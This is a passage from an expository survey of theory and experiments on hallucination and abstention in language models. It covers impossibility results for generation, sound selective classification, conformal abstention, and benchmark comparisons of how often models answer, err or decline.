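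Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, require broader output. They treat K as the set of facts and call any output outside K a hallucination. Their generator is a probability distribution that changes as more examples arrive, and its range is the set of strings it could output. The generator is consistent if its range eventually contains only valid strings that are not among the examples, and it has breadth if its range eventually contains every such string.

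No generator can have both properties for every K in the integer example. An adversary can defeat it in stages:

1. Reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on. These examples fit the language that starts at 0, so a consistent generator must eventually have no negative numbers in its range. Wait until this happens.
2. Reveal −1, then continue with the next positive numbers. The examples now fit the language that starts at −1, so the generator must eventually have nothing below −1 in its range. Wait again.
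3. Reveal −2, and continue in the same way forever.

If at some stage the generator never excludes the lower numbers, the adversary stays at that stage. K then has a lower end, and the generator's range always includes invalid numbers. Otherwise, the adversary passes through every stage and reveals every integer, so K is all the integers. But at the end of each stage, the generator's range was missing infinitely many valid negative numbers, so the generator never settles on a range with breadth.

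Kleinberg and Mullainathan use an adversary of this kind to show that identification can be impossible, and the same adversary also works against breadth. A generator that may omit finitely many valid numbers still fails, because it omits infinitely many at the end of each stage. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) points out that this framework puts no limit on the generator's computing power, so the difficulty is a lack of information.

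A generator whose range is every unrevealed integer above the smallest one seen never hallucinates. If K has a smallest element, the generator also achieves breadth once the adversary has revealed that element. It fails to achieve breadth only if K is all the integers. A generator whose range always includes every unrevealed integer has breadth for every K, but it hallucinates whenever K has a smallest element.

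### How general the conflict is

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers every collection of languages that a learner cannot identify from examples. If a generator were both consistent and had breadth, its range and the examples together would eventually make up exactly K. A learner could then compare this set with each language on the list, checking more and more strings, and choose the first language that matched on every string checked so far. Every wrong language before K would eventually fail the comparison, so the learner would identify K, which is impossible for these collections.

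This argument requires a program that can decide whether a string is in the generator's range. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such a program exists for any generator that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as today's language models do. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, prove a similar conflict between validity and a requirement they call exhaustive generation. They also characterise the collections for which exhaustive generation is possible.

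The conflict disappears if the generator also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the integer example, it can assume that K is all the integers until it sees a number labelled invalid. If K starts at −i, it will eventually learn that −i is valid and −i−1 is not, which identifies K. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that negative examples make breadth possible for every list of languages, and they take this as support for using human feedback after pretraining. I think that is reasonable, but real feedback covers only a tiny share of the false statements a model could make.

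Another option is to accept partial breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei have since designed an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial fraction of the target language.

Allowing some errors does not always increase that fraction. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection for which no amount of hallucination improves breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement to produce preferred strings promptly. It finds strong impossibility results for generators that must avoid hallucination, but shows that generators that rarely hallucinate can produce a usefully broad range of strings promptly.

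### Caution without an "I don't know" output

The generator in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game must output a string at every step, so it cannot abstain. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) lets the generator add several strings at once and tolerates some invalid ones, but still requires at least one new string at each step. In both settings, a generator can be cautious only by limiting itself to safe strings.

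An abstention could be one of the safe strings. Suppose each string is a question followed by a reply, and "I don't know" is a valid reply to every question. A generator could then keep writing new questions, each followed by "I don't know", and never be wrong. It would lack breadth because it would never write a question with its answer. Kalavasis and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that outputs only "I am a language model".

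A separate abstention output would make a bigger difference if the generator were allowed no errors, even early ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a collection in which K consists of an evenly spaced sequence, such as 3, 5, 7, …, and any finite set of extra integers. The examples so far might all be extras, so for any new number j, K might consist of those examples and all the integers above j, which would make j invalid. A generator that must be right in every possible case would therefore have to abstain forever.

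But a generator that may err at first can succeed on this collection. It takes the two largest examples and continues their spacing, so after 11 and 13 it outputs 15. Once the adversary has revealed all the extras and gone far enough along the sequence, every output is valid, though the generator cannot determine when it has reached that point. Success in the limit is a much weaker guarantee than soundness, and a generator can achieve it where a sound system could output nothing.

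Narrow output resembles low coverage, and the integer example lets us compare them. If the question is "Is x in K?", a sound system can return Yes whenever x is 0 or more, because every candidate for K contains those numbers. It can also return Yes for every negative x from the smallest revealed number upward. It must abstain on every other negative x, because K might contain x or might start just above it. If K is all the integers, the system eventually answers every question correctly, but at any given time it is still abstaining on infinitely many of them. If K starts at −i, the system never returns No for the numbers below −i, although No is correct. A generator's range doesn't distinguish numbers that warrant a No from numbers that warrant abstention, because it leaves out both.

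The analogy fails when someone else chooses the question. A generator that never outputs −50 hasn't refused a request, because nobody asked it about −50. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also study a version with prompts, but the generator must complete each prompt validly and cannot decline.

Breadth is also more than most users need. Someone who asks for a soup recipe needs one good recipe, and it doesn't matter if the model could never have produced the others. Someone who asks for a birthday needs one particular date, and a model that can't produce it can only abstain or be wrong. Low coverage is a problem for both users, but a lack of breadth is a problem only if it excludes every acceptable answer. Breadth matters more in work such as writing fiction or proposing hypotheses, where people want variety.

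### An auction between a model's components

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's components as bidders in an auction. Each component holds some knowledge and reports it to influence the answer. It receives some value from the final answer and makes or receives a payment, which is abstract and could represent, for example, a training penalty.

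Karpowicz wants four conditions to hold:

- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the others report.
- Information conservation: the payments always add up to zero.
- Participation: a component with relevant knowledge never loses by taking part.
- Knowledge-constrained optimality: among the answers that the model's relevant knowledge supports, the system chooses the one with the highest total value to the components, minus a cost for differing from the truth.

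His theorem is that, under some technical assumptions, the four cannot all hold when the components' knowledge is contested. "Contested" here roughly means that all the components have the same relevant fact.

The smallest case has two components that know the same fact, which is worth 1 to the answer. To make honesty the best policy, the payments must follow a formula from auction theory. With that formula, they can balance only if a certain total splits into two parts, one depending only on the first component's report and the other only on the second's. In the simplest version of Karpowicz's model, the total is just the value of the answer:

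| | Component 2 withholds the fact | Component 2 reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 withholds the fact | 0 | 1 |
| Component 1 reports it | 1 | 1 |

If the total split in this way, the two diagonals of the table would have the same sum. But one adds up to 1 and the other to 2, so the payments cannot balance. If the components held different facts, each worth 1, the bottom-right entry would be 2. Both diagonals would then add up to 2, and the payments could balance.

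Nothing in this example is false. Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean a violation of his idealised conditions, which he describes as excess confidence. He says the theorem does not prove the output is incorrect.

### Which condition an abstention fails

Suppose a system ignores every report, always outputs "I don't know" and sets all payments to zero. A component can't gain by misreporting, because its report changes nothing. The payments add up to zero. No component loses, because the value of an answer can't be negative in the model. The first three conditions therefore hold, so whenever Karpowicz's theorem applies, the system must fail knowledge-constrained optimality.

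Karpowicz explains that the formal participation condition does not require components to disclose every fact, though his opening example might suggest otherwise. In the example, a user asks about the outcome of negotiations between two countries. The model knows that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz faults a complete abstention for failing to use what the model knows, which sounds like a failure to participate.

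Disclosure comes in through the cost in the optimality condition. The cost counts both the true facts that an answer leaves out and the false ones it includes. Suppose that a complete answer about the negotiations contains three facts of equal weight, including the outcome:

| Answer | True facts omitted | False facts included | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "I don't know" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The two known facts, and "I don't know the outcome" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
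| The two known facts and an invented outcome | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This measure ranks the invented outcome above complete abstention, which is bad for anyone who might act on the answer. The optimality condition avoids this problem because it is limited to answers the model's knowledge supports. Of the two that remain, the partial answer is better.

I think this condition is a fair demand on a useful model, because it requires the model to share what it knows but never to guess. A model that knows nothing relevant to a question loses little or nothing by abstaining. But a model that fails the condition was less helpful than it could have been, and it would be misleading to count that as a hallucination in the sense of a false assertion.

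A system can also meet this demand without making false statements. It can choose the best supported answer and use payments that make honesty each component's best strategy and leave no component worse off, without requiring the payments to balance. If its reasoning is valid and the question contains no false assumptions, everything it asserts is true. Karpowicz's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that states everything relevant it knows and abstains on the rest. Such a model's only flaw would be that its internal payments, which users never see, don't balance.

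Karpowicz lists several limits on the theorem. The proof never uses the participation condition, because the other three already conflict. If honesty has to be a component's best policy only on average, payment schemes from 1979 can balance the account. Under his main definition of a component's value, the conflict also disappears if a single available answer can express all the relevant truth. A birthday fits in one short reply, so the theorem gives little reason to expect errors on such questions.

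Karpowicz also proves a version that does not involve contested knowledge, for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. He adds up a measure of how poorly each component alone predicts the next token, then subtracts the same measure for the whole model. The difference is positive for any token, so the result also applies to a model that reliably outputs "I don't know". In his worked example, a tiny transformer correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", and the difference is 5.563. Merging two components on paper changes this number without changing the model's output, so he treats it as a diagnostic of the accounting and does not use it to judge whether an answer is supported or true.

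## Learners that never err and how much they can answer

A program that memorizes its training data is sound whatever the facts are, but it cannot answer new questions. A learner needs some prior information about the facts to answer new questions without risking an error. Learning theorists express this information as a class of functions, a collection of possible answer keys that includes the true one.

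Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, study learners that take examples and output a program that answers Yes, No or "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if the program's Yes and No answers are always correct, a property also called soundness. A program that always abstains would meet this requirement, so they also require the learner to be useful. For any ε and δ above zero, the learner must run in polynomial time and, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a program that abstains on at most a fraction ε of new questions.

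### Answer only when every candidate agrees

Let F be the class and f the true function in it. A function in F is a candidate if it gives the correct answer to every training example. The agreement rule handles a new question x in three steps:

1. Find the answer that each candidate gives to x.
2. If all the candidates give the same answer, return it.
3. Otherwise, abstain.

The rule is sound because f is itself a candidate, so any unanimous answer is also f's answer.

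El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that no sound rule can answer more than the agreement rule. Suppose another rule answers y to a question on which the candidates disagree. Some candidate g gives a different answer. If g were the true function, the training examples would be the same, so the rule would still answer y and be wrong. A rule that is sound for every function in F must therefore abstain whenever the agreement rule does.

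The argument about 3+3 in the section on the diagonal proof has the same form, except that g could be any computable function there, whereas here it must belong to F. The fewer functions F contains, the fewer ways an answer can be wrong. The rule does not take confidence into account, so the learner must abstain if even one candidate among a million gives a different answer from the rest, however implausible that candidate is.

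### A cutoff and a list of arbitrary facts

Suppose the correct answer for a number x between 0 and 1 is Yes if x is at or above an unknown cutoff, and No otherwise. F contains one function for each possible cutoff. The learner receives 99 examples drawn uniformly at random. If the largest No example is 0.592 and the smallest Yes example is 0.611, the cutoff must lie between them. The agreement rule returns No up to 0.592, returns Yes from 0.611, and abstains in between.

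The 99 examples divide the interval into 100 gaps with an average length of 1%. The gap around the cutoff is about twice as long on average, because a cutoff is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. More exactly, for a cutoff c, the expected length of the gap is

(2 − c¹⁰⁰ − (1 − c)¹⁰⁰) / 100,

which is very close to 2% unless c is near 0 or 1. The rule therefore answers about 98% of new questions, all of them correctly, although it has seen only 99 numbers.

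Let F contain every possible function from questions to answers, so that no answer gives any information about another. For any unseen question, F contains candidates that fit all the examples and differ only on that question. The rule therefore abstains on every unseen question, as a sound model must with the unseen birthdays. The optimality proof shows that no sound rule can answer more questions.

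The two classes need very different amounts of data. With a cutoff, about 200 random examples are enough for 99% coverage. With 10,000 equally common arbitrary facts, the same coverage takes about 46,000, because the learner has to come across nearly every fact and will see many of them several times.

### How much data zero error takes

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement rule abstains on at most this share of new questions:

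(|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

Here, |F| is the number of functions in the class and m is the number of random examples. If there are fewer possible questions than functions, the number of questions replaces |F|. With 1,000 functions, 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.7%.

A learner that always answers, using any one candidate, has an error rate of at most (ln |F| + ln(2/δ)) / m, or about 0.012% with the same numbers. This bound grows with the logarithm of |F|, while the bound on abstentions grows with |F|, so avoiding errors entirely can take far more data than keeping them rare.

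El-Yaniv and Wiener show that some classes do require this much. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is defective, and F contains one function for each possible defective item. Each example of a non-defective item rules out only one function. Someone who always guesses "not defective" is right about 999 of the items before seeing any examples. A sound learner must abstain on every unseen item until it finds the defective one or eliminates all but one.

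An infinite class can be easy, as the cutoff shows, but it can also reduce coverage to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(". An unknown straight line between the arcs separates the Yes points from the No points. For any finite set of examples and any new point on either arc, some line cuts off just that point, putting it on the other side and keeping every example on the correct side. The candidates therefore disagree about every new point, so the agreement rule abstains on all of them.

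For an ordinary learner on the same problem, a standard bound that they quote implies that any line fitting 100,000 random examples is wrong on less than 0.1% of new points, with probability at least 99%. A user would have to choose between a learner that is almost always right and one that never answers.

This arrangement of points is contrived. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that if the points come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the rule's coverage approaches 100% as the number of examples grows. They also give a fast way to apply the rule without listing infinitely many lines. The program adds the new point to the examples as a Yes and checks whether a line still fits, then does the same with a No. If both labels work, it abstains.

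### Learning a complicated rule in lessons

For other classes, computing time is the main obstacle. Under a common assumption in cryptography, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule that a logical formula of moderate size can express, even if the algorithm is allowed to be wrong sometimes. Rivest and Sloan avoid this problem with a teacher who breaks the rule into small parts and teaches one part per lesson.

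An example is a simplified tax rule that decides who counts as a taxpayer's dependent. The teacher might first teach "is my child or my parent", then "is under 19 or in college", and later combine these with conditions about income and support. Each part joins two earlier items with "and" or "or", so the learner can list every possible version of the part and keep those that fit the examples. In later lessons, it uses an example only if the remaining versions of each earlier part agree on it, because it then knows the correct values of those parts.

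The final program answers when the remaining versions of every part agree. In a rare case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, it may output "I don't know" instead of making a mistake. It can also identify which part the versions disagree on, so the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that part.

### A limit on the number of abstentions

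These results about coverage assume that new questions come from the same source as the examples. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, drop this assumption and let an adversary choose each question. If the learner abstains, it then sees the correct answer. Any answer it gives must be correct (for numerical answers, within a chosen tolerance). The learner succeeds if its total number of abstentions stays below a fixed limit, however long the adversary continues.

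With a finite class and no errors in the data, the agreement rule abstains at most |F| − 1 times. It abstains only when the candidates disagree, and the correct answer then eliminates at least one of them. Once one candidate is left, the rule never abstains again. A learner that memorizes answers abstains at most once on each question, so its limit is the number of possible questions.

Li and colleagues compare memorization with the agreement rule using the example of a bar that has one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker, and the owner wants to predict fights without knowing who is who. With 20 regulars, there are 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the agreement rule abstains at most 379 times. Memorization could require an abstention for each of the 1,048,576 possible groups of customers.

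The number of abstentions can also have a small limit when the class is infinite. In another example, the cost of each step of a journey depends on the unknown prices of three goods. If one unit of each costs 3 in total and a unit of the first costs 1, the learner can work out that the other two together cost 2, even if it has never been shown that combination. With three unknown prices, it has to abstain at most three times.

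But avoiding all errors can also require exponentially many abstentions. Suppose a rule requires several properties to be present together, and there are 40 properties in all. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses No when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while a sound learner may have to abstain about 2²⁰ times, or roughly a million. This can happen when the properties form 20 pairs and the rule requires one property from each pair, which allows 2²⁰ possible rules. If the adversary presents an object with exactly one property from each pair, the object satisfies only one of these rules, so a No eliminates only that rule.

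*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) examines learners that may make a limited number of mistakes to reduce their abstentions. In the search for one defective item among 1,000, a learner that guesses "not defective" until it is corrected is wrong once and never abstains, while a sound learner may abstain 999 times.

### If the class is wrong or the data contain errors

The proof of soundness requires f to be among the candidates, and this condition can fail in two ways. The first is that the chosen class does not contain f. Suppose a drug works at doses between 0.3 and 0.8, but the learner assumes that it works at every dose above some cutoff. If no example is above 0.8, every candidate may falsely predict that a dose of 0.9 works. More examples would help in this case, because a failure at 0.9 would rule out every remaining cutoff and show that the class was wrong. But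 the learner may give a false answer before it sees such an example.

A single error in the data can also eliminate f. Suppose the true cutoff is 0.6 and someone mislabels the example 0.59 as a Yes. If the largest No example is 0.58, the remaining candidates all have cutoffs between 0.58 and 0.59, so they all return Yes for 0.595, which is false. When the facts are arbitrary, such as birthdays, a learner that has memorized a wrong one will repeat it.

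Some of the methods tolerate noise, but then they no longer guarantee zero error. Rivest and Sloan mention a version of their procedure that tolerates a few wrong labels but has a somewhat weaker guarantee. Li and colleagues consider a learner that estimates how often a biased coin lands heads. It abstains for about 1,060 tosses to reduce the chance of being off by more than five percentage points to 1%.

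The problem is harder when f is missing from the learner's class, and Li and colleagues leave that case open. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, prove that under certain conditions a learner that may abstain can match the best function in its class wherever it answers. That function may still be wrong, and the learner then repeats its errors. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) still assumes that the correct labels come from a function in a known class.

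This assumption is reasonable for a cutoff or a logical rule that somebody wrote down. For the questions people ask a chatbot, nobody knows of a class that is certain to contain the truth and small enough that its members agree on much. Developers who want guarantees for language models have therefore mostly accepted a small rate of error.

### Choosing an error rate in advance

Conformal abstention sets a limit on the rate of false answers without assuming anything about the form of the true function. It uses a calibration set, which here means a collection of questions with known answers that the developer uses to set a threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to a language model as follows:

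1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of false answers, α.
2. For each question, sample several answers from the model. Ask the model which of them mean the same thing, and take the answer that matches the most others. The number of matches is its score.
3. Do this for all n questions in the calibration set, and check the selected answers against the known ones.
4. For each possible threshold, let w be the number of calibration questions on which the score reaches the threshold and the answer is wrong. Choose the lowest threshold at which (w + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.
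5. Give the selected answer to a new question if its score reaches that threshold, and otherwise abstain.

The table shows an invented example with 999 calibration questions, ten sampled answers per question, and α = 5%.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers, w | (w + 1)/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 420 | 42.1% |
| 7 | 500 | 81 | 8.2% |
| 8 | 420 | 49 | 5.0% |
| 9 | 300 | 20 | 2.1% |

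The developer chooses a threshold of 8, and the system answers about 42% of questions.

The method assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if they all come independently from the same source. The new question is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Adding 1 to w allows for the possibility that the system gets the new question wrong as well. At the chosen threshold, there are therefore at most 50 wrong answers among the 1,000 questions, and the chance that the new question is one of them is at most 5%. (The full proof also has to deal with the fact that the threshold depends on which question is new, but a higher threshold can only remove wrong answers.)

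The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between samples cannot reveal an error the model makes with complete confidence. Such errors also occur in the calibration set, where they raise the threshold. A poor score therefore lowers coverage, and if these errors are frequent enough, the system has to abstain on everything.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. In the table, 49 of the 420 answers are wrong, so the error rate among answered questions is nearly 12%. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with high probability, but these require more abstentions or a looser limit.

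### Coverage and error in recent experiments

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, try to guarantee the accuracy of the answers a model gives, which matters more to someone reading an answer. They set the share of questions the model will answer, then use Bayes' rule to bound the share of those answers that are correct. For example, a model might be right about half of all questions. If the filter lets it answer half of the questions and keeps 80% of its right answers, then 80% of the answers it gives are correct.

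Their bound requires the model's true accuracy on all questions, but they substitute its accuracy on the calibration set. A model with a true accuracy of 50% has about an 18% chance of answering at least 55 of 100 calibration questions correctly, which would make the bound too high.

They also derive a new confidence score from the model's internal activity and test it on small open models with three to eight billion parameters. Across six datasets, the models' accuracy on the questions they answered averaged 75.0%. This was higher than with the other scores tested, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

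Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, report coverage and error for a somewhat larger model, Qwen3-14B. They compare two filters on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For the first, they ask the model whether its own answer is correct and convert its response into a probability. For the second, they train a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers. Each filter releases an answer only if the estimated probability that it is correct exceeds a threshold. They use thresholds of 65% and 85%, and the table shows results averaged over both. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

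| Filter | Coverage | Errors among answers | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own assessment | 20.2% | 23.0% | 15.6 | 4.6 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26.4 | 4.5 |

The selector gave many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Both filters withheld most answers, and neither came close to soundness. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so some of the errors may be correct answers worded differently.

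They set the filters' probabilities with 500 TriviaQA questions and then applied them unchanged to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions. The selector scored worse on NQ-Open than a system that always abstains, under a rule that penalized errors according to the threshold. Their method is not conformal and has no formal guarantee, but a conformal threshold also relies on new questions resembling the old ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) likewise tunes thresholds on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee if the questions change.

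One remedy is to keep adjusting the system while people use it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives a method for doing this when an adversary may influence the questions and feedback. After T questions, the error rate can exceed its target by an amount proportional to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of questions halves the possible excess. The system needs some feedback on its answers, which is often missing when users ask a chatbot something they cannot check.

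### Average guarantees and worst cases

A conformal guarantee holds whatever the true function is, while the theorems by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli and by Imamura show that there are some facts or questions on which every computable system that answers too much fails. These results are compatible because a conformal system is allowed both to abstain and to make errors.

The diagonal proof constructs the facts after the model is fixed, so that every definite answer the model gives outside its training data is false. If a developer calibrated the model on questions about those facts, all its answers to them would be wrong, and the threshold would rise until coverage fell to at most about 5% of the questions. The remaining answers would still be false, but the guarantee allows that many errors, so it would hold.

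For undecidable questions, Imamura's theorem limits the coverage of sound systems, but a conformal system doesn't have to be sound. It can give infinitely many false answers and still keep its error rate below 5% if people rarely ask those questions. The guarantee does not apply if a user writes a program that does the opposite of what the system predicts and asks only about that program, because the questions then don't resemble the calibration set.

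A developer also cannot recover soundness by setting α to zero. If the model makes no errors on the calibration set, (w + 1)/(n + 1) is still 1/(n + 1), which is above zero for any finite number of calibration questions. A guarantee of 1% requires at least 99 questions, and a guarantee of 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

A conformal system can go below the lower bound from Kalai and colleagues, again because abstaining makes its output miscalibrated to the training text. Rare questions do not explain this, since the bound concerns average rates.

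## Abstention measured in language models

The chatbots people use lack the guarantees described in the previous section, but anyone can ask them questions with known answers and count how often they answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain. The first three rows of the table repeat figures from OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, discussed in the first section, and the other four are calculated from them. Scores are per hundred questions, with one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and a deduction for each wrong answer.

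| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy when answering | 46% | 24% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

Per hundred questions, the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than the older model. It scores higher when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.04 points. Both models were free to abstain, but neither came close to being sound. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, and a program that always abstains scores higher than both models when the penalty is 1 or 3 points.

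The negative scores are a little unfair, because nobody told the models about the penalties. The comparison is also between two different models, so it doesn't show how many correct answers either model lost by abstaining.

### The answers a model withholds

Kalai and colleagues measured this in the *Nature* version of their paper by giving the same two models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without an instruction to guess. They call the newer model GPT-5-mini. In the instruction, they told each model that only fully correct answers would receive credit, so it should make its best guess if unsure.

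| Model | Told to guess? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The first row differs from OpenAI's earlier figures by several points, so small differences between separate test runs don't mean much. The change in GPT-5-mini when it was told to guess is far larger. It answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, which produced 5.8 percentage points more right answers and 55.9 points more wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

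GPT-5-mini was therefore fairly good at choosing when to abstain, avoiding nearly ten wrong answers for each right one it gave up. But the 5.8 points it lost were more than a quarter of the right answers it could give.

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini. The older o4-mini led in the ordinary test because it guessed more often, so its lead was not evidence of greater knowledge.

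### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. The 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech proves that abstaining is never the best response under such a scheme, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers being right. The proof assumes that at least one of a finite number of possible answers is right. The probabilities must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

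Even a random guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. Giving the model a search engine doesn't change the incentive to guess, because some searches fail and a wrong answer still scores no worse than abstaining.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. By the calculation in the first section, answering then raises the expected score only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. The first version of the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%. Its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version. Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties.

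Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025, to see how language models are usually graded.

| How the benchmark is graded | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
| Multiple choice or a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
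| Automatic check that the response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Tests of whether a program works | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may score an invented answer above "I don't know". Its guidelines suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations.

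Some tests reward abstaining. One question in the BBQ test is whether a Christian or a Muslim planted a bomb, given only that both were seen running away. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But BBQ appears on a separate safety leaderboard, not the main one that Kalai and colleagues examined.

The survey establishes that the incentive exists but does not measure how much that incentive affects the models that companies release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of SimpleQA and had slightly lower accuracy on the test than its predecessor, so accuracy on one test is evidently not the only factor in OpenAI's release decisions.

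More direct evidence comes from using tests as training material. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made it more likely to invoke tools it did not have, even though the problems involved no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the model learning always to answer, because the training never rewarded it for declining. That explanation fits the result, but other side effects of the training could also have caused it.

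Training language models to reason may make them worse at abstaining. Ravikumar reports that Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench, an abstention benchmark, from 20 datasets and found that reasoning training degraded abstention by 24% on average. This average covers only two pairs of models, so it doesn't establish that reasoning training must have this effect.

### Telling a model what an error costs

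Scores change when a benchmark penalizes errors, and they change again when the model knows about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues measured both effects in the SimpleQA experiment with four models that the first section mentioned. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
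3. If they are consistent, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

The next table shows results from tests in February 2026 with no stated penalty. The error rates come from subtracting published scores, so they may be off by about one percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Right after the check | Wrong after the check | Accuracy when answering after the check |
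|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 72% | 61% | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 53% | 42% | 14% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 51% | 36% | 15% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 55% | 34% | 20% | 63% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the check improved all four scores. GPT-5's score, for instance, rose from 5 to 28 points per hundred questions.

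For each right answer lost, the models avoided roughly two to four wrong ones. GPT-5-mini's own abstentions achieved a better rate, but the check may still be worthwhile, depending on the penalty for an error. With a penalty of 3 points, the figures in the table give Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 34 with the check and GPT-5 about zero, while the other two remain below zero. Like the agreement score in conformal abstention, the check misses errors that the model repeats consistently, so it can't make a model sound.

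Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped, even without the check. With a penalty of 1 point, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 per hundred questions, GPT-5's from 5 to 18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 7 to 14, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46. The prompts expressed the penalty as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. In all cases but one, the models abstained more when this credit increased.

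The four models did not abstain enough. A model with accurate confidence that answers only when it is more than 75% sure should be right on more than 75% of the questions it answers. All four models had negative scores at a penalty of 3, as the first section mentioned, so less than 75% of their answers were right. They also fell short of 90% when the stated threshold was 90%. The models behaved more cautiously, but their confidence was still higher than their accuracy.

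Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so their results do not rank the four companies. SimpleQA contains only short factual questions, and results on other questions can be worse. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index by Jackson and colleagues that also deducts one point per error. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it. Developers have begun to report such scores. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes a "net score" with the same penalty.

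### A signal that comes too late

One explanation for overconfidence is that a model has no information about whether it can answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found evidence against this for unanswerable questions. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. Some of their questions had no definite answer, while others came with a passage or a set of documents that did not contain the answer.

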